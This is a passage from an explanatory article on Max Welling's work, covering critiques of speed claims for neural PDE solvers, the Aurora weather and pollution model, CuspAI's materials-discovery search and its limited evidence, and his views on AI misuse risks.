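Welling's message-passing paper is among the 60. It met the rule on equal accuracy but not the one on efficient methods, because it used slow implementations of conventional solvers. Using better implementations, McGreivy and Hakim found that the network was about 1,000 times slower than the conventional method on both Burgers' equation and the wave equation. They also list the paper among six that gave runtimes for some equations but not others. They had assessed an earlier version. Brandstetter and colleagues uploaded a new one after hearing from McGreivy, whom they thank in the published paper.

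This removes the paper's claim to speed but not its contribution to training. The two training techniques also greatly improved the Fourier neural operator. That result comes from comparing networks with each other, so it doesn't depend on how slow the conventional solvers were.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out bad results. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 gave only positive ones and none gave only negative ones. They then compared the 76 articles with 60 on PINNs, whose researchers would have known that their method was slower. Speed or cost relative to a standard solver appeared in 80% of the abstracts for the 76 articles and 8% of the PINN abstracts. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of selective reporting, but not proof. PINN researchers may have seen no need to repeat what everyone in the field knew.

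The counts on weak baselines are firmer, though they depend on two people's judgement. When the pair were unsure whether an article met a rule, they counted it as passing. They also emailed every article's authors and received 15 replies. Seven agreed, six disagreed and two added information, and the pair changed six ratings as a result. In a published comment, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepted that fair comparison was a challenge and called for stronger benchmark problems.

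### When a surrogate pays off

Even a fair speed comparison leaves out the cost of making the surrogate. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many queries it must answer before it saves any computation:

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{solver}} - t_{\text{surrogate}}}$$

The numerator is the time it takes to generate the training data and train the surrogate. The denominator is the time the surrogate saves on each query compared with a solver of the same accuracy.

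In an invented example, a solver takes 10 hours per run. A team runs it 1,000 times to produce training data and spends another 500 hours training a surrogate, for a total of 10,500 hours. The surrogate takes 0.01 hours per query, which saves 9.99 hours each time, so it makes up the 10,500 hours after about 1,050 queries. Now suppose a better solver gives equal accuracy in 0.1 hours, including for the training runs.

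| | Original solver | Better solver |
|---|---|---|
| Time per solver run | 10 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Data and training | 10,500 hours | 600 hours |
| Time per surrogate query | 0.01 hours | 0.01 hours |
| Speed-up | 1,000-fold | 10-fold |
| Break-even point | about 1,050 queries | about 6,700 queries |

Both columns use the same surrogate. If the team discovered the better solver only after generating its data with the slow one, the surrogate would need nearly 117,000 further queries to save the full 10,500 hours and break even.

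The number of queries a neural solver must answer before it saves computation overall varies widely with the problem. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) compared eight neural solvers with conventional ones matched for accuracy. The networks often needed hundreds of thousands of queries to break even on simple textbook equations, but typically only a few thousand on a new benchmark of fluid flowing past several obstacles. The conventional solver for those flows was far slower, and making its grid even slightly coarser to speed it up caused large errors. The break-even point also fell when the team moved from one dimension to three, simulated for longer, or made the flow less steady. The networks' errors rose on these harder problems, but the computation a conventional solver needed for the same accuracy rose faster.

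A finer grid alone does not have this effect. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) tested a Fourier neural operator on Darcy flow, the slow movement of fluid through porous rock. With 1,000 training examples, the break-even point rose from about 30,000 queries on a 64 by 64 grid to 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. The extra cells made the network slower but no more accurate, so a conventional solver on a coarse grid could still match its accuracy.

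Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, left out the resources needed for data and training, which favours the networks. They tested Darcy flow, a two-dimensional fluid and the air pressure on a vehicle. In all three tests, the networks were faster when low or moderate accuracy was enough, and conventional solvers did better when high accuracy was needed. The vehicle result may overstate the network's advantage, since the network was compared with OpenFOAM, a general-purpose program that McGreivy and Hakim describe as inefficient.

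These results support a narrower version of Welling's argument. A surrogate is worth building to screen many designs when each simulation is slow and a moderate error is acceptable. An engineer can then check the best designs with a conventional solver.

### Aurora

Among the projects Welling worked on, Microsoft's weather model Aurora is the largest test of the idea. He and Brandstetter co-wrote the Aurora paper, *A foundation model for the Earth system* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, Nature, 2025), with 16 others. Aurora is a foundation model, meaning that its developers trained it on a broad range of data and then adapted it to particular tasks.

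Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters. It learned to predict the next state of the atmosphere by pretraining on more than a million hours of data, including past forecasts, climate simulations and reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a numerical model. One part of the network converts data with different variables and resolutions into a common form, a transformer moves that form forward in time, and a third part converts the result back into a map. For longer forecasts, Aurora takes its own predictions as input, as the message-passing solver does.

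The developers then fine-tuned the model for air pollution using 2015 to 2022 data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), Europe's operational system. Pollution is harder to predict than weather because it also depends on emissions and chemistry, and conventional pollution models can require even more computation than a global weather forecast. In a September 2025 interview with the conference organiser World Summit AI, Welling singled out this result as evidence that a model trained to predict the weather could learn to predict air pollution.

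According to a press summary by Nature Asia, Aurora beat seven forecasting centres on every target measured for five-day cyclone tracks, and did better on 92% of targets in ten-day weather forecasts. It also performed well on air quality and ocean waves. Each training experiment took about four to eight weeks, while conventional models take years to develop. Aurora's developers noted that this speed was possible only because conventional methods had already built up the data.

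An outside group has since tested the pollution version on a full year that was not in its training data. In *Global and regional performance of the aurora foundation model*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared its five-day forecasts of fine particles throughout 2025 with CAMS and with readings from 3,540 monitoring stations. Over the first three days, Aurora's global average was closer than the CAMS forecast's to the CAMS analysis, which is the service's best estimate of actual conditions. But at every lead time, the CAMS forecast had a lower normalised error, which also counts misses that cancel out in the average.

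The station data were mixed too. Aurora's average error across China was slightly lower than the CAMS forecast's, 0.25 against 0.26, and it tracked a severe haze in December 2025 better than CAMS at most time steps. In East Asia as a whole, however, it overestimated summer pollution by 54%, and it tended to underestimate the highest concentrations. Li and colleagues call it competitive, which is fair because it did not clearly beat the conventional system.

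Its speed advantage is much clearer. The pollution version produces a five-day global forecast in under a minute, according to *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026). That version uses typical monthly emissions rather than current ones, so a sudden change in traffic or industry can affect its forecast only through the pollution already in its starting data.

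Microsoft Research has released versions of Aurora for weather, air pollution and ocean waves, and other researchers now build on them. *Xaurora* (2026) makes small changes to turn Aurora into a generative model, which can produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. *MAUSAM* (2025) tests Aurora and other AI weather models against observations of the South Asian monsoon.

### Why weather is a stronger test

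McGreivy and Hakim left weather out of their review, so their count does not apply to Aurora. A weak baseline is also harder to choose in weather forecasting, because new models can be compared with strong forecasts from public agencies, which have improved them for decades and score them against new observations every day.

In 2023, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* compared Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, with the leading European system. Pangu-Weather had a smaller error on every variable tested and ran more than 10,000 times faster. A coarser grid would have made the European system faster but not normally more accurate, so this result avoids the most common flaw in the PDE papers.

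Weather forecasts can also be checked against measurements instead of a solver's output. In most PDE studies, the same program produces both the training data and the test answers. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) shows that networks trained this way pick up the program's numerical errors. A network that copies those errors can then score as well as or better than one that has learned the physics. Readings from a monitoring station or barometer do not contain these errors. Many weather scores lack this advantage because they use reanalyses, which are partly the product of a numerical model. The station data in Li and colleagues' study are therefore better evidence than their comparison with the CAMS analysis.

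Success on one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Aurora's perfect score was for cyclone tracks, which depend mainly on large-scale winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* explains that a storm's intensity also depends on small-scale processes near its core, which take too much computation to simulate in detail over a very large area. Forecasters need both the track and the intensity to issue a useful warning.

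In 2022, Bishop named weather forecasting as one use for networks trained on numerical solutions. Aurora fits that description only in part, because its reanalysis data also contain decades of measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Its pollution version can take over the slow step of calculating the forecast, but each forecast still starts from an analysis of the current state of the air by CAMS, the conventional system.

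## New materials: the search, its speed and its misuse

Forecasters can check a weather model against new readings every day, but chemists have to make a predicted material before they can check it, and making it can take weeks or months. This delay affects the last part of Welling's argument, that fast predictions will let people search for better molecules and materials.

Searching the space of possible molecules was one of Welling's first goals for the Amsterdam lab, and it is now CuspAI's whole business. He founded the company with Chad Edwards, a chemist who had worked at the quantum computing firm Quantinuum, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Welling, its chief technology officer, describes the product as a search engine. A chemist types in the properties a material should have, computers and laboratories produce a list, and the chemist reviews it and refines the query.

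### How the search works

Most possible materials have never been made or even recorded in a file, so they can't be searched the way a web search engine searches existing pages. In *A Year at the Cusp* (CuspAI, 2025), a review of the company's year, Welling and Edwards put the number of chemically plausible compounds well beyond 10⁶⁰. A computer checking a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10²⁶. The search therefore begins with a generative model, which proposes candidates likely to have the right properties.

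The candidates then go through a series of simulations. Welling told Latent Space that simulations needing little computation come first and remove everything obviously useless, and more demanding ones follow. The few candidates that remain go to a laboratory. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Stage | Candidates tested | Cost of each | Total cost | Time | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
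| Quick screen by a neural network | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 | 1 week | 10,000 |
| Force-field simulation | 10,000 | $1 | $10,000 | 1 week | 500 |
| DFT calculation | 500 | $40 | $20,000 | 2 weeks | 20 |
| Synthesis and measurement | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 | 20 weeks | 2 |
| Pilot production and durability tests | 2 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 104 weeks | 1 |

Running DFT on all million candidates would cost $40 million, so the cheap tests save a lot of money. With them, computing takes only 4 of the 128 weeks and about 1.4% of the money, so even instant, free simulations would barely reduce the total time or cost.

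More accurate simulations would help more. If they let the chemists find the same two good materials among 10 samples instead of 20, that would save $100,000 and, at one sample a week, 10 weeks. Accuracy also matters early on, because an early test can reject a material that would have worked, and that material won't be tested again.

The laboratory results then go back into the models, so the choice of experiment matters too. CuspAI picks experiments partly for how much they should reduce the models' uncertainty. One common rule gives each candidate the score

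$$\text{score} = \mu + \kappa\sigma$$

where μ is the predicted performance, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and κ sets how much learning is worth. With κ = 1, a material predicted at 5.0 ± 0.2 scores 5.2, while one predicted at 4.5 ± 1.0 scores 5.5. The laboratory makes the second one, which may turn out better and will teach the model more either way.

Welling calls the laboratory a "physics processing unit", by analogy with the processors in a data centre. He says that in an experiment nature does the computation, and that it is the fastest computer possible, though bulky and hard to program. The comparison works well for accuracy, since a real material has none of DFT's errors, but less well for speed. Even when a reaction is quick, preparing, purifying and measuring the sample is slow, and in the example the laboratory takes five times as long as all the computing. In February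 2026 Welling said that CuspAI had so far left experiments until the end, and that he wanted to run many of them quickly and feed the results straight back.

He also said the automation began with chemists choosing the tools and running them in order by hand. If a porous material turned out to collapse when shaken, the team added a stability test. Software agents can then take over the sequence piece by piece. By the summer of 2026 the company had a platform called MIRA. According to the launch announcement in North American Clean Energy, *CuspAI Launches 'AI Materials Foundry' a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, partners can use it to design materials, simulate them, plan their synthesis and coordinate laboratory tests.

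### What CuspAI has produced

The company has released data and software that anyone can inspect. It worked with Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology on OpenDAC, a dataset about materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. The dataset has more than 100 million data points, according to Fortune (2025). The data come from DFT calculations, so researchers can use them to train surrogate models but not to confirm that any material works.

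In April 2026 CuspAI also released kUPS, a free program for molecular simulation. The company reported that kUPS simulated carbon dioxide entering a porous crystal 49 times faster than RASPA, the most widely used tool for the job. Much of the gain may come from the hardware, because kUPS ran on a graphics processor and RASPA on a single core of an ordinary processor. In a test of molecular motion, where both programs used the same force field, kUPS was 1.8 times faster.

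There is less evidence about the materials themselves. In September 2025 Welling told World Summit AI that the company had finished designing some candidates and that they were "currently being synthesized and tested". That December he and Edwards wrote that a project called SkyVault had taken carbon-capture materials from design through synthesis and experimental validation in six months. They gave no figures for how much carbon dioxide the materials absorb, how much energy it takes to release it, or how long the materials last. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the materials would lower the cost of carbon removal, which Welling said some estimates put at $800 a ton.

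CuspAI has given more detail about its work with Kemira, a Finnish company that sells water treatment chemicals. Kemira wanted materials to remove PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial pollutants, from drinking water at concentrations below one part per billion. CuspAI designed metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), crystals made of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. MOFs are full of tiny pores that chemists can adjust to hold particular substances.

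The two companies announced the results in May 2026, in a release that Water Online published as *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential To Remove 'Forever Chemicals'* (2026). CuspAI searched a space of about 300 trillion possible structures and delivered more than 5,000 designs with data on three PFAS molecules. The partners narrowed these to about 20 candidates, and the process took six months in all. At one second per structure, a single processor would need about 9.5 million years to simulate all 300 trillion, so the search must have skipped nearly all of them.

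The release contains no laboratory measurements. The 20 candidates were moving on to "further development and testing", which would put them at the start of the fourth row in the example above. They still have to beat granular activated carbon, the current leading treatment. This is especially hard for MOFs, because the crystal must survive in water for a long time and be cheap enough to use in bulk.

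Investment in CuspAI has grown much faster than the supporting evidence. Fortune reported a valuation of $520 million in September 2025. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) reported that it had reached $2.6 billion by July 2026. The company had raised another $450 million in a round led by Kleiner Perkins and NEA, with money from Jeff Bezos's investment fund. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, also invested (Sovereign AI, 2026).

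According to Dina, CuspAI confirmed the funding on the day it announced the AI Materials Foundry, a coalition of more than 45 companies and research organisations. Nvidia supplies computing power, and Meta supplies a model that simulates atoms. Members such as the Henry Royce Institute (2026), a British centre for materials research, bring laboratories, which could help with the slowest part of the search. But most of the partners quoted on CuspAI's web page *Join the materials discovery revolution* talk about what they hope to achieve, and only Kemira reports having received candidates.

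As of December 2026, no CuspAI material appears to have published measurements or to be in commercial use. This is unsurprising for a company less than three years old, and some results may be secret for commercial reasons. CuspAI's funding and partnerships show that well-informed people expect discoveries, but not that it has made any. According to eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* (2026), laboratory tests must still show whether the candidates can be made, are affordable and can be used.

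Welling has set himself a similar test. He wants AI to be essential to making an important material that reaches the real world, and he thinks the field needs such a breakthrough before it really takes off. He also told Latent Space that the amount of money going into AI for science suggests "we are creating a new bubble".

### Hopes and forecasts

Welling's statements about the pace of discovery vary a lot in how firm they are and how much they cover.

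| Date | What he said | Kind of statement | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | In ten years "we will have cracked the problem of understanding molecules" | Hope; he called it a dream | Also new catalysts, new drugs and materials designed "on the fly" |
| September 2025 | A project shows that the process can go from years to months | Report of a result | Design; the candidates were still in testing |
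| September 2025 | In decades to come, new materials might make energy practically free and end shortages of food and water | Hope | No firm date |
| February 2026 | Complete automation will not happen in the next five years | Forecast | Making a material and bringing it into the real world |
| February 2026 | A breakthrough material will come before full automation | Hope | No date; chemists closely involved |

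Welling's 2021 hope has almost five years left to come true, but it will be hard to judge because he never defined "cracked". His February 2026 forecast is clearer. He expects chemists to keep deciding which candidates are good, and he thinks a "dark lab" that finds interesting materials by itself is a long way off. He also thinks people will need to retrain the models and set up different equipment for each new class of material.

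His company has made bolder claims. When the Kemira partnership began, the announcement in Water Online (2025) said AI could cut materials discovery from up to a decade to as little as six months. Two months later the founders promised candidates "up to 10x faster". These claims are easy to misread because "discovery" can end with a list of designs, a laboratory sample or a product. In the invented example, the first four stages take 24 weeks but the product takes about two and a half years, so "years to months" could be true of those stages but not of the product. The May 2026 release is clearer, limiting the six months to the discovery phase.

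Welling has a financial interest in how people judge this field. He argues that materials underlie almost everything, including AI itself, since language models run on chips and better chips now need new materials. The argument is reasonable, but it also favours his company. When World Summit AI asked him which use of AI deserved more attention, he named materials discovery and admitted he was biased.

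### Evidence from other laboratories

Other teams have published more than CuspAI, and outside chemists have checked some of their best-known claims. The largest example is Google DeepMind's GNoME. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and listed 381,000 of them as the most stable. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. For instance, the list included compounds of scarce radioactive elements, which few people could ever use.

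The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, went further and made its materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) disputed this and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

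Much of their objection concerned disorder. A simulation usually gives every atom a fixed place, but in a real crystal two similar metals often swap places at random. As a result, the computer predicts a new, ordered compound, while the powder made in the lab is a disordered one that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues estimated that this explained about two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes. The robots worked quickly, but the automated analysis was not reliable enough to identify what they had made.

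A similar dispute followed MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft's AI for Science team. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A partner laboratory made one of its proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, a fairly good match from a single request. But Juelsholt (2025) argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the sample was a compound first reported in 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the test shows that the model can find a known material with a requested property, but not that it can invent a new one.

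For MOFs, the class of material CuspAI designed for Kemira, the evidence is more encouraging but still limited. *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2025) noted that experiments had so far confirmed only a handful of inorganic materials from generative models. MOFs are harder for such models because their structures are large and varied. The team's system of AI agents proposed hundreds of thousands of MOFs, and the team succeeded in making five.

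Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, have also produced useful results since the A-Lab dispute. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) at MIT described one called CRESt in *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*. It explored more than 900 chemical mixtures, ran about 3,500 tests and found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. This supports Welling's picture of experiments inside the loop. The team measured the performance directly, so the result doesn't depend on a simulation being right. The search still took three months, and the catalyst has yet to be shown to work outside the laboratory.

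Getting from a good sample to a product has traditionally taken much longer. The White House's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the usual time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years. A manufacturer has to make tonnes of the material instead of grams, keep the quality steady and show that it lasts. Some products also need approval, and a drinking-water filter, for example, must not leak metal or anything else harmful. AI can help plan these steps, but nobody has yet shown that it shortens the path from design to product as much as it shortens design.

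Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated AI progress. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Welling is both an AI expert and a company leader.

Todd's examples include company revenue and scores on a mathematics benchmark, and software can grade a mathematics answer almost at once. Much of a materials search also happens in software, where Welling's five-year forecast could easily prove too cautious. Agents may soon choose the simulations, read the literature and plan the experiments with little help. Robots can also shorten laboratory work by running many samples in parallel. Durability tests and factory construction are less likely to go faster than expected, although accelerated ageing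 can shorten the tests. Todd's finding is therefore a good reason to expect fast progress before laboratory work begins, but a much weaker reason to expect new materials on the market within months.

### Misuse and other risks

Welling has written and spoken about AI risk only occasionally. In January 2015 he wrote a short discussion note, Welling (2015), in *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. He asked whether AI might improve itself out of control, whether and when it could seriously threaten humanity, and whether researchers should refuse money from military agencies, but he left these questions open. He described the loss of privacy as one of the "more realistic short term threats", and recalled that the researcher Latanya Sweeney had identified a Massachusetts governor's health records in supposedly anonymous data. He also worried about insurers and social networks that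 can predict what people will do. But he thought strict privacy rules might stop researchers from combining health records to improve treatment.

Ten years later, when World Summit AI asked Welling for his nightmare scenario, he began with dual use, the risk that people could misuse tools built to design medicines or materials. He called for guardrails in the tools and for industry, researchers and regulators to keep powerful technology out of the wrong hands. He also said that AI must not be used to manipulate society or threaten democracy, and he wanted more transparent systems and a better-informed public.

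People can use molecule-design tools to find harmful compounds as well as useful ones. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) took a model that normally avoided toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them. The need to make a harmful molecule in a laboratory gives some protection, but automating laboratories could weaken it, so the people who run automated laboratories would need to check what they are asked to make.

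Welling said CuspAI focuses on problems of "social good", such as clean energy, and has a duty to tell decision-makers about dual use. He didn't describe any guardrails that the company itself uses. Asked when human-level AI would arrive, he said only that there was a lot of uncertainty.

In November 2026 Welling gave a long video interview to the Dutch science site Beste-ID. *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica* (Baijens, 2026) introduces the interview as covering the opportunities and dangers of AI, and quotes him as saying "we are in the middle of a revolution". The written introduction doesn't name the dangers, so the September 2025 interview remains his most detailed recent statement in print on risk.
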